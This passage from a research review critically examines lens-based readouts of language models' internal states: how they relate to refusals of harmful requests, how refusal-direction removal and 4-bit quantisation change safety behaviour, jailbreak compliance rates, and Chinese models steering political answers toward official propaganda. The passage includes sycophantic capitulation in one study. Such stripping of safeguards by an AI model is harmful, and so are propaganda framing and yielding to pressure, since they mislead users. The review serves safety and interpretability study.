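The result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and no result based on only four disagreements could be. Six in the same direction would have given $p$ = 0.031. The J-lens's advantage also depends on the cut-off. In the four cases where the lenses disagreed, the J-lens ranked the true word 8th or 9th and the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st, so the lenses would have tied with a cut-off at the top 25 words.

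Ni and Zou (2026) made a larger comparison in *Silent Dissent*, applying both lenses at the final prompt position. They asked four open-weight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted participants in the conversation then unanimously gave a wrong answer. When a model gave in and repeated it, they checked whether the middle step, in this case "Spain", was still among each lens's top 100 words. They then subtracted the rate at which an unrelated country or other entity appeared there. They had fixed the layers and hypotheses before collecting the test data.

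In Qwen3.5 4B, the J-lens rate was 0.85 above the control, compared with 0.06 for the logit lens. The figures were 0.22 and 0.00 in Qwen3.6 27B, and 0.24 and 0.05 in Gemma 4 E4B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the J-lens rate was only 0.03 above the control. For the larger Qwen model and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where the J-lens did better than the logit lens on separate development questions, which favours the J-lens. The Gemma comparison is fairer because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens.

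As in Minerva, much of the gap comes from the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens also placed the missing step above the control, about as clearly as the J-lens in Qwen 3.6 27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma. A person who reads only the top few words will often see more with the J-lens, but a program that compares the scores of chosen words may gain little from it.

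The two studies also show that the useful layers have to be found separately for each model. They lay between 61 and 94 per cent of the way through Minerva, but Ni and Zou's rules selected only layers 52 to 55 of 64 in the larger Qwen model and layers 17 to 23 of 32 in Llama. The band from Claude would have included many layers that these rules excluded.

### What the word lists can miss or distort

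The lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have their own token. In a test where Claude considered blackmail, the lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for about 12,700 common words, including long ones, and it listed "blackmail" directly. But this variant sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does. The model's vocabulary also affects what researchers can find. Nanda's group noticed that in Qwen, ambiguous sentences brought up Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". They suspect that models with English vocabularies have the same concept but no single token for it. The single-token limit matters for political prompts because the names of censored events and people often span several tokens. Even when the lens lists all the right words, it does not show how they relate.

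The Jacobian lens can also be inaccurate because the Jacobian describes the effects of tiny changes, while the activations it is applied to are large and the later layers are not linear. Averaging over ordinary text also dilutes the effect of an activation that promotes a word only in rare contexts, such as requests for weapons. Gurnee and colleagues found that the choice of text made little difference and that a lens fitted on just ten passages outperformed both other lenses, but they tested this on general language tasks. Researchers studying refusals could check for dilution by fitting a second lens on harmful requests and comparing the word lists.

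A lens is also specific to one set of weights. Post-training changes the layers that the Jacobian summarises, so a lens from a base model may not suit the chat version. Ni and Zou had access to a ready-made lens from the Gemma base model, and they fitted a new one on the chat model for their main results.

A word's absence from the list proves little, because models use some information without putting it in the J-space. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which Dehaene and Naccache discuss in their commentary, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but still wrote in Spanish when it only had to continue the text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a heavily trained behaviour could also bypass the J-space. Refusal is heavily trained, so a model might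 refuse without any word for danger appearing in the list.

The presence of a word can also mislead. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in Claude's J-space on most trials, almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. If a question about bombs brings up "bomb", that doesn't show how the model assesses the question. Words that are not in the prompt, such as "unsafe" in the Tylenol example, are more informative. With 50 tokens, 32 layers and ten words per list, a single prompt also yields 16,000 entries, so anyone looking for something sinister will probably find it. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the words in advance and comparing each prompt with a close control.

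Davide and Collovà tested 124 pairs of prompts, each a risky request and a version with the risky words replaced. They chose one set of words that signal compliance and another that signal caution, then measured the difference between the highest J-lens score in each set. In two of twelve categories, sycophancy and breaches of confidentiality, the risky version shifted the balance reliably towards caution after correction for multiple tests. The harm category shifted the same way, but with only four pairs the result was inconclusive ($p$ = 0.06).

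## Do the words ready before the answer match what the model then does?

One would expect a model to refuse if "illegal" and "cannot" fill the J-lens's word lists at the final prompt position, and to answer if "sure" and "step" do. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested this in six open-weight models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters. Using their protocol, JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), they counted several kinds of word in the lists and compared the counts with how often each model refused and how often it gave a harmful answer.

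### From word lists to a score

The harmful prompts are the 313 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the benchmark's makers wrote some, generated others with language models and took the rest from older collections. They kept only requests that the major providers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The 320 controls are questions that sound alarming but are harmless, 250 from XSTest and 70 from OKTest.

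Prosvirnin and colleagues fitted a lens to each model on 100 passages of ordinary text. For every prompt, they counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked tokens at each layer appeared in each of six lists of English, Chinese and Russian words.

| List | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 170 | unsafe, illegal, dangerous, cannot, apologize |
| Compliance | 47 | sure, here, step, provide, recipe |
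| Harm | 84 | weapon, malware, poison |
| Evasion | 49 | bypass, conceal, loophole |
| Hedging | 22 | usually, probably, maybe |
| Softening | 16 | however, although, instead |

They added up the counts over all layers. Suppose a model has two layers and we keep three words from each. A harmful request gives "illegal", "cannot" and "recipe" at the first layer, and "cannot", "dangerous" and "here" at the second. Its safety count is 4 and its compliance count is 2. In Qwen3-4B, where the lists hold 3,500 words per prompt, counting repeats, the harmful requests averaged 442 safety words and the controls averaged 72.

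SafetyAUC is the AUC of the safety count. ComplAUC is the same measure for compliance words, so a value above 0.5 means these words appear more with harmful requests. Both measures give a word in 100th place as much weight as one in first place. An alternative weighting gives the word at rank $r$ a weight of $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.15 for 100th. In the five models with intact refusal training, this weighting changed the SafetyAUC by at most 0.007.

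To measure behaviour, Prosvirnin and colleagues had each model answer every prompt, choosing the most probable token at each step. They counted an answer as a refusal if its opening matched a pattern of stock phrases. StrongREJECT's automatic grader, a small fine-tuned Gemma model, scored each answer for harm from 0 to 1, and they used a threshold of 0.5 to classify answers as harmful.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

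| Model | SafetyAUC | ComplAUC | Harmful answers | Harmful requests refused | Controls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.242 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| SafeRL-4B | 0.976 | 0.503 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.662 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.497 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.597 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B without its refusal direction | 0.593 | 0.838 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

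SafeRL-4B is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, and the model in the last row is a version with the refusal direction removed. Prosvirnin and colleagues included these two to check that their measures respond to known increases and decreases in safety.

The altered model's SafetyAUC is clearly different from the others, and the smallest model's is too, though less so. The score does not separate the other four models, which differ by only 0.006 even though their measured refusal rates range from 0 to 95.8 per cent.

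Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B have nearly the same SafetyAUC, yet Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests was 20 percentage points lower, and it gave 21 answers graded as harmful, compared with Gemma's 7. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma refusing more readily, which also led it to refuse 47 of the harmless controls, compared with Qwen's 13. This is plausible, because two models can rank the prompts equally well but start refusing at different signal strengths.

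Some of the difference may also come from how refusals were counted. The pattern found no refusal in 77 of Qwen's answers, but the grader rated only 21 answers harmful, so at least 56 were neither flagged as refusals nor rated harmful. Some of these could be refusals phrased in ways the pattern didn't cover. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared a similar detector with human labels on answers from models with fewer than two billion parameters. The detector found only a third of the refusals, missing those written with a curly apostrophe and those that followed a long preamble. The sample deliberately included extra cases of both kinds, but even without them the detector found only 60 per cent of refusals.

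ComplAUC is harder to interpret, because a high score for compliance words doesn't necessarily mean that a model is willing to help with harmful requests. Gemma scored 0.662, far above Qwen3-8B's 0.242, but refused nearly all such requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the words come from polite refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions", which contains two compliance words. They therefore warn against comparing ComplAUC between model families.

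### Did safety words precede the harmful answers?

Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers to 64 of the 313 requests, despite a SafetyAUC of 0.895. Prosvirnin and colleagues count it and SafeRL-4B among the models that internally distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones but still give harmful answers. For this to be true of Qwen3-1.7B, that distinction has to be present on those 64 requests. The researchers report the SafetyAUC only for all harmful requests together, but this limits what the score could be for the 64 alone.

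Let $A$ be the SafetyAUC for all harmful requests, $s$ the share that led to harmful answers, and $A_s$ the SafetyAUC for that share alone. The overall value is a weighted average of $A_s$ and the SafetyAUC for the remaining requests, which cannot exceed 1. Therefore

$$A_s \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{s}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, the limit is 1 − 0.105/0.204 = 0.485. The 64 requests may have had no more safety words than the controls, which would mean the model gave harmful answers precisely where the signal was missing, or they may have had many more. Prosvirnin and colleagues could find out by comparing the safety counts for these 64 requests with those for the rest.

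For SafeRL-4B, the limit is 1 − 0.024/0.345 = 0.930, so the 108 requests that led to answers graded as harmful must, on average, have had more safety words than about 93 per cent of the controls. The safety words were clearly present before these answers, so the remaining question is whether the answers were really harmful.

Prosvirnin and colleagues argue in their discussion that the grader misjudged SafeRL-4B's answers. They say that every answer to a dangerous request first points out that the request is illegal and then suggests something else. The refusal pattern does not match this opening, which would explain the refusal rate of zero, and the grader may mistake a long, helpful alternative for harmful instructions. Their conclusion contradicts this account by using the same model as an example of one that recognises danger and still discloses harmful information.

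SafeRL-4B's training makes the first account plausible. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the model with a reward of at most −10 for an unsafe response and at most −5 for a refusal, and scored any other response for helpfulness. The best strategy was therefore to give a safe, useful answer without refusing. On a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, one automatic judge rated 98.1 per cent of the model's answers safe, up from 64.7 per cent for the original Qwen3-4B. A stricter judge rated 86.5 per cent safe, up from 47.5. In the JADR results, by contrast, the share of harmful answers rises from 4.8 to 34.5 per cent.

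StrongREJECT's scoring rules, on the other hand, should protect such answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula for the version in which a language model applies a written rubric:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

Refusal is scored 0 or 1, and the other two ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. The judging instructions printed in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) count an answer as a refusal if it contains no specific information that would help with the request. A purely safe alternative should therefore score zero, however detailed it is. The fine-tuned grader in JADR was trained on scores of this kind, and *TamperBench* (2026) found that the grader's scores largely agree with those from the rubric version.

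A small grader could still misgrade answers in a style that was rare in its training data, and the judges' results for SafeRL-4B suggest that it did, at least in part. Reading the 108 answers would show how often it was wrong.

### Lost recognition or lost refusal words?

Removing the refusal direction left few safety words in the lists. The average number fell from 442 to 18.5 for harmful requests and from 72 to 19.1 for controls. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that safety is broken in the altered model's internal representation, not only in its answers.

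The safety list can't show whether the words ready before the answer match what the model then does, because it mixes words for refusing, such as "cannot" and "apologize", with words for risk, such as "dangerous" and "illegal". In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose the J-lens vector for "cannot" is (1, 0) and the one for "dangerous" is (0, 1). An activation of (3, 1) gives "cannot" a score of 3 and "dangerous" a score of 1. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so "cannot" falls to 0 while "dangerous" stays at 1. A count of both words together would drop, even though the activation's component for "dangerous" is unchanged.

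Some words for risk probably disappeared from the altered model's lists too. If they made up more than 4 per cent of the original 442 places, which seems likely, some must be gone, because only 18.5 places remain. But models often explain a refusal by calling the request illegal or dangerous. A model that is no longer going to refuse is less likely to say these words, so the lens would list fewer of them. Since Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harm and refusal, the altered model may still represent harm in a form the safety list does not capture.

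The separate harm list looks like a way to check, since it contains no refusal words:

| Model | AUC of the harm list | Harm words per harmful request | Harm words per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.814 | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.733 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.610 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B without its refusal direction | 0.526 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| SafeRL-4B | 0.493 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.381 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

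The harm score can't show whether the altered model still recognizes harmful requests. The altered model scores close to chance, but SafeRL-4B scores even lower, and in Qwen3-1.7B the controls tend to have more harm words than the harmful requests. Both of those models have fairly high or very high SafetyAUCs, so a low harm score isn't good evidence of lost recognition. The word list consists mostly of weapons, poisons and the like, which also come up in harmless questions, and in the smaller models it matches only one or two words among thousands.

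Adding up all layers may also hide a signal present in only a few. The altered model's safety words separated the prompts with an AUC of 0.77 at the best layer, well above the 0.593 for all layers added together. This is weak evidence of recognition, because the best of 35 layers will score high partly by chance. The best layer was also layer 4, a depth at which Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in Claude's word lists.

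A better test would divide the safety list into refusal words and risk words and score them separately. Prosvirnin and colleagues stored the top 200 tokens for every layer and prompt, so they could do this without running the models again. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction without a fixed list. A language model judges whether each word from the lens names a harmful goal, a means of achieving it, a recognised hazard or a safety measure. It sees the prompt and one word at a time, but not which model the word came from. But the readings come from positions within the answer, so some of the words may reflect what the model has already written.

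### Refusals without safety words

A model can also refuse nearly every harmful prompt while its SafetyAUC is close to chance. In *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, preference optimisation on examples of refusal raised the refusal rate of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters from 5 to 96 per cent, while its SafetyAUC fell from 0.728 to 0.541. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, refusals rose from 28 to 99 per cent, and the SafetyAUC rose only from 0.537 to 0.634. These results come from one training run per model, and the fall in the smaller model's SafetyAUC depends on which safety words are counted.

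The same work trained linear probes on ten models with up to four billion parameters, including models that refuse and models that comply. The best probe for each model scored at least 0.994 out of 1 at telling StrongREJECT requests from XSTest controls, while the safety words scored between 0.39 and 0.94. An activation can evidently separate the two sets without making the model likely to say anything about safety. The probes may have learned to recognise the two collections, so these scores don't show that all ten models represent danger. None of the ten had its refusal direction removed, and a probe tested on closely matched prompts would be most useful on a model like that.

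In some examples, the safety words reflect the model's caution more than the danger of the question. In Gemma 2 9B, a harmless XSTest question about choking an opponent in judo brought up "Sorry" and "apologizing" in a late layer. A question about killing in a video game had a similar effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. These are extreme cases, picked because they had the most safety words of all the controls. If the models went on to refuse these questions, the readout correctly predicted their behaviour, even though the questions were harmless.

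### Dependence on the words and the prompts

Prosvirnin and colleagues fixed their lists before the evaluation, but included only word forms that had appeared in the evaluated models' readouts. The lists therefore suit these six models, five of which are from the Qwen3 family. A model that tends to use different words for danger could score lower even if it recognised danger just as well.

They state that the AUC is robust to changes in the word lists but publish no test of this. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* tests it with an independent list of 108 English safety words and a lens that leaves out effects on later positions. Gemma 2 9B still scored 0.965, and a later version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.954. High scores for models of this size evidently do not depend on one list.

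Scores for very small models are much less stable. Across eight models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, dropping a random half of the safety words changed the SafetyAUC by as much as 0.37. In early trials, refitting the lens with different random numbers gave the same model scores from 0.479 to 0.828. The scores of Qwen3-1.7B and the altered model may be similarly uncertain, because the published intervals account only for the choice of prompts. For a version of Qwen3-1.7B without its refusal direction, the independent measurement gave 0.293, which is far below chance and means the controls usually had more safety words than the harmful requests.

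The harmful requests and controls also come from different collections, but that alone does not produce safety words. The altered Qwen3-4B showed almost no difference in safety counts between the same harmful requests and controls, and the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored only 0.582 on nearly the same sets. But refusal training may make a model respond to the form of a request, as Wang and colleagues' probes did when they flagged instructions for making bread. The resulting refusal words would raise the SafetyAUC even if the model had not detected any danger.

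Comparing the two halves of XSTest would again be a stricter test. StrongREJECT also chose requests that leading models refused, so the harmful set contains few borderline cases. A SafetyAUC of 0.97 on such requests is weak evidence about milder ones, which models are more likely to answer.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

Developers usually store each of a model's weights with 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits so the model takes up less memory. A weight can take 256 values with 8 bits, but only 16 with 4 bits. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the original's size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) notes that people often run such copies after testing only their general abilities.

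Prosvirnin and colleagues repeated their measurements on 8-bit and 4-bit copies of all six models. SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011 in the 8-bit copies. It changed more in the 4-bit copies, which fits the results in *One Vector or Many?* (2026), where 4-bit rounding moved average activations by 7 to 11 per cent and 8-bit rounding moved them by 2 to 3 per cent.

To combine the two kinds of words in one number, Prosvirnin and colleagues define the Safety Headroom:

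$$\text{SH} = \text{SafetyAUC} - (\text{ComplAUC} - 0.5)$$

It falls when safety words become worse at separating the prompts, or when compliance words shift towards harmful requests. For Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding lowered the SafetyAUC by 0.041 and raised the ComplAUC by 0.047. Both changes reduce the headroom, so the total change is

$$-0.047 - 0.041 = -0.088$$

which takes it from 0.798 to 0.710. The table gives the changes for all the 4-bit copies, along with the models' behaviour before and after.

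| Model | SafetyAUC | ComplAUC | Headroom | Harmful answers | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.000 | +0.013 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.006 | +0.038 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.004 | +0.048 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| SafeRL-4B | +0.003 | +0.003 | 0.000 | 34.5% → 32.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.041 | +0.047 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
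| Qwen3-4B without its refusal direction | +0.086 | +0.012 | +0.073 | 90.4% → 87.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

In the three ordinary Qwen models, compliance words shifted towards harmful requests, but none of the three gave more harmful answers with 4 bits, and all three refused slightly more often. These behavioural results don't support Prosvirnin and colleagues' claim that greater compliance with dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantised models. The extra compliance words could come from refusals that contain words like "provide". The researchers acknowledge that a change in the style of refusal would affect the headroom.

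They also say that 4-bit rounding partly restored safety words and refusals in the altered model, perhaps by blurring the precise edit that had removed the refusal direction, but the refusal rate was zero before and after rounding. Safety words for harmful requests fell from 18.5 to 15.2. SafetyAUC rose because safety words for the controls fell further, from 19.1 to 13.5. The share of harmful answers did fall, but only by about nine out of 313.

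Changes this small are hard to interpret, because rounding can alter individual answers without making a model more or less safe overall. Kaya gave three chat models of three to four billion parameters the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let them continue. Even with 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not change significantly, the judged label changed for 3 to 10 per cent of the prompts.

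Four-bit rounding produced larger shifts in the behaviour of two of Kaya's models, in opposite directions. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content for 24.2 per cent of the prompts, up from 18.0. Llama 3.2 3B did not shift on this measure, but when it chose its own opening words, it complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the shifts depended on exactly how the rounding changed the weights. The rounding also moved both models' activations along the refusal direction, but other kinds of rounding did too without changing behaviour, so a shift in activations was not enough to predict a shift in behaviour.

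How refusals are counted can also distort the measured effect of quantisation. Abbas and colleagues applied the same 8-bit and 4-bit methods as JADR to eight models. With 4-bit quantisation, an improved keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals, but harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points after correction against human labels. If quantisation changes how a model phrases its refusals, a detector that matches fixed patterns may count a change in wording as a change in safety.

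### JADR as a screening test

Prosvirnin and colleagues propose JADR as a first check on a modified model, before anyone tests its answers. A developer would hold back a copy whose SafetyAUC or headroom is lower than the original's. They say such a drop should meet a statistical criterion, but publish no confidence intervals for the changes in headroom. On the published values alone, the rule would hold back the 4-bit copies of Gemma and all three ordinary Qwen models, although none of them gave more harmful answers than its original. The 4-bit copy of the altered model would pass, because the rule compares it with an original that already answers nine in ten harmful requests.

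The researchers do not claim that passing the check certifies a model as safe, and they advise against a universal cut-off for the SafetyAUC. They expect the lists to miss danger that a model would express in a phrase or description instead of a single listed word. They also point out that six models, two chosen as extremes, can't represent all families and sizes, and that anyone using a new architecture needs to recheck how many words per layer to count.

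They also stress that a layer whose word lists separate the prompts well does not necessarily cause refusals. In an additional experiment, they restored the full-precision weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model, choosing the layers by the refusal direction instead of by AUC. They report that this noticeably changed the model's behaviour, but they give no figures.

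## What do readouts show about politically censored topics?

In safety experiments, the subject of a prompt is hard to separate from the model's response because chat models refuse most harmful requests. The two are easier to separate with politically censored topics. When asked about the killings around Tiananmen Square, some Chinese models refuse, some repeat the government's account, and others answer accurately. Researchers can therefore ask several models the same question and check whether their activations differ as much as their answers do.

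Chinese open-weight models are also useful because their restricted subjects are well known and outsiders can check the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) add in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that researchers usually study dishonesty in models they have trained to lie, and that such lies may be unusually easy to detect. Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their models to censor for their own reasons, so the behaviour is closer to what an auditor would meet in practice.

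### Different answers to the same questions

Frank compared how four models answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Linear probes had already separated political prompts from controls in all four, although the probes may have detected Chinese subject matter instead of political sensitivity. Human reviewers classified the answers and could assign one answer to several categories.

| Model and developer | Official framing | Accurate | Refused | Evasive | Factual errors |
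|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 3% | 0% | 12% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (DeepSeek) | 78% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 34% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 34% | 0% | 59% | 19% |
| GLM-4 9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 88% | 12% | 3% | 0% |

A readout that only identifies the subject can't predict which of these answers a user will get. Frank calls the learned link between recognising a subject and how the model responds "routing". The term describes a pattern in behaviour. Frank has not located a component that does the routing, and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

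Frank's percentages are based on 32 answers per model, but the Chinese set has only 16 prompts. The published totals indicate that half the answers came from models with an unrelated direction removed from their activations. Those answers used official framing exactly as often as answers from the unmodified models, so they add little information. The two raters agreed perfectly on refusals and well on official framing, but much less on evasion, so the 59 per cent for Phi-4-mini is one of the less reliable figures.

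The language of the question also matters. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model related to GLM-4, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 prompts in English but refused some questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship in Chinese, so it evidently had the information. The evidence that language affects Qwen3 8B is weaker. Its refusal rate doubled from 12.5 per cent in English to 25 per cent in Chinese, but it refused four prompts in each language, and the Chinese set was half the size. The English set also includes neutral questions, while the Chinese set has only hostile ones, so tone could explain the difference.

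Frank concludes that language changes the model's response but not its recognition of the subject. Larger studies support the first part of this claim. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models that accept images as well as text. Official framing appeared in 16.0 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 per cent of those to English prompts, and was more common in Chinese for all nine models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that deflection, such as sending the user to official channels, made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. But neither study measured activations, and Frank's probe results come from a separate set of 48 prompts, so we don't know whether the internal signal is the same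 in both languages.

### From refusal to narrative steering

Narrative steering means answering a question with a slanted official framing instead of refusing it. Frank had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (repeats party talking points and denies established facts). The scores below cover answers to the 16 Chinese prompts and exclude refusals.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Refusal rate | Average steering score |
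|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |

Frank presents this as a shift from refusal to steering. If the judge's scores are roughly right, the Qwen3.5 models show that a model can refuse nothing and still censor heavily. The trend is much less certain. Refusals rose before they fell, and Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B differ on only four prompts, too few to rule out chance. Steering was also high from the start, averaging 4.83 out of 5 over 12 answers, which left little room for an increase.

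The judge may have inflated these scores. In a related test on 96 answers, Gemini labelled 43 as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed with only 14 of those labels. However, the judge gave scores of about 1 to answers about comparable Western events, so it was not simply penalising political subjects. Small sets of prompts can also give unreliable results. In Frank's screening of 46 models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects more than Western ones by 88 percentage points when tested with eight prompts, but by only nine points with 32.

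Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that steering has increased, with 2,412 answers from each of four generations of Qwen vision-language models, all with nine billion parameters or fewer. Official framing rose from 4.8 per cent of answers in the oldest generation to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 per cent in the next three. Refusals fell from 9.0 per cent to 5.4 and 2.0, then rose to 4.6. The judge that labelled the answers missed more than half of the framing that human experts identified, so the true framing rates are probably higher. The newer models also differ in size and design, and their answers are about four times as long, which leaves more room for a slanted phrase.

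The distinction between refusal and steering matters for internal readouts because researchers often label refusals by matching stock phrases. In Yang and colleagues' data, one such detector caught 73 per cent of refusals but only 4.6 per cent of answers with official framing. A probe trained on its labels would learn to classify a propaganda answer about Tiananmen as ordinary compliance.

China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) shows what steering can look like in a model's reasoning text. The organisation used a technique called "thought token forcing" to get a Chinese model to write out instructions to itself, including to focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. The model wrote this text while it was answering, and the text may not describe what determined the answer. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, by s314, likewise describes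 a trained template of "denial or propaganda". That description fits Frank's scores for Qwen3.5, but it adds little evidence because it comes from an informal post that one reader thought a language model had written.

### Recognition without censorship

Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is Frank's main example of a model that recognises censored subjects but doesn't censor them. It refused none of the political prompts in English and one of the 16 in Chinese. Frank says probes on the model detect political content with high accuracy, and concludes that 01.AI never trained it to censor the subjects it recognises.

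There is too little published evidence for that conclusion. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems. Yi is also missing from the table of probe accuracies on held-out subjects, and the paper gives no steering score for it. Frank argues that a model can pass a refusal test while slanting every answer, and that objection applies to Yi as much as to Qwen3.5. GLM-4 is a better example, because people read its Chinese answers and found most of them accurate.

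The stability of the direction from control prompts to political prompts does vary with behaviour. Frank repeatedly resampled the 48 prompts, recomputed the direction, and compared it with the original. In Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity was above 0.95 from the middle layers onwards, and the two Qwen3.5 models were similarly stable. In Phi-4-mini it was 0.58 to 0.83, and in GLM-4 it was 0.55 to 0.80. Frank suggests that training a model to censor makes the direction clearer. But all three stable models belong to the Qwen family, so something else they share could be the cause. Frank gives no figure for DeepSeek-R1, which would be an informative comparison because it steers heavily and comes from another developer.

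### Do political and safety refusals share a direction?

Frank computed the political direction from the 24 political prompts and their controls, and the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.07 at every depth. One might expect them to be similar if political censorship used the same mechanism as safety refusals.

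In GLM-4, the similarity was 0.93 in an early layer and fell to about zero in the late ones. When Frank replaced the political prompts with a broader and more provocative set, the early value dropped to 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.30. The results also changed with the number of safety prompts. An earlier estimate from only eight pairs was −0.11 for GLM-4 and 0.83 for Yi, compared with 0.06 for Yi using the larger set.

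The value of 0.93 therefore describes two particular sets of prompts, not a fixed property of GLM-4. GLM-4's political direction is unstable, which may explain part of the change. The two directions could also have agreed because the political and harmful prompts differed from their controls in the same irrelevant way, such as length. Frank did not test for this.

Near-zero similarity doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. Wollschläger and colleagues found many refusal directions at right angles to each other, all of which could produce refusals. Frank believes something similar happens in Qwen3 8B, and states that removing the safety direction removes the model's political censorship. The detailed results don't support that statement. With the safety direction removed, 35 per cent of answers were still political refusals, another 23 per cent were evasive and none was fully accurate.

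Frank also tried Qwen3 8B's political direction in GLM-4. The two models' directions had a similarity of 0.004, and refusals fell only from five of 48 to four. Frank takes this to mean that the models learned independent representations of the same concept. But nothing in training makes separate models order their dimensions the same way. If one toy model represents censorship as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), and both use their active dimension in the same way, the similarity is 0 even though the mechanisms are identical. A fair comparison would first need to map one model's activation space onto the other's.

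### Does the political direction affect the answer?

The readings above come from the last token of the prompt, before the answer. To test whether the political direction influences behaviour, Frank removed it and had the models answer again. Frank reports the results for GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini together, with 32 answers in each condition.

| Type of answer | Unaltered | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
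|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive in the official manner | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Invented or lacking content | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

After the direction was removed from these models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive answers fell from six to four. Two raters disagreed about 19 of the 96 answers, so changes of two are within the uncertainty of the labels. There was also little censorship to remove, since almost half the answers were accurate beforehand. Frank concludes that the models answer correctly once the direction is gone, but the safest conclusion is that removing it did no obvious damage to their factual accuracy.

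The effect is clearer in Qwen3 8B. Intervening on a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced refusals on that subject from about 100 per cent to zero. This is causal evidence, although half of the eight test prompts had also been used to tune the intervention. A direction computed from eight subjects had a much smaller effect, reducing refusals on a broader set of 72 prompts from 17 to 13 (23.6 to about 18.4 per cent). Directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction changed the count by at most two. A replication with separate tuning and test prompts could not test the effect because the unaltered model refused none of the test prompts, although Frank describes it as confirming the result.

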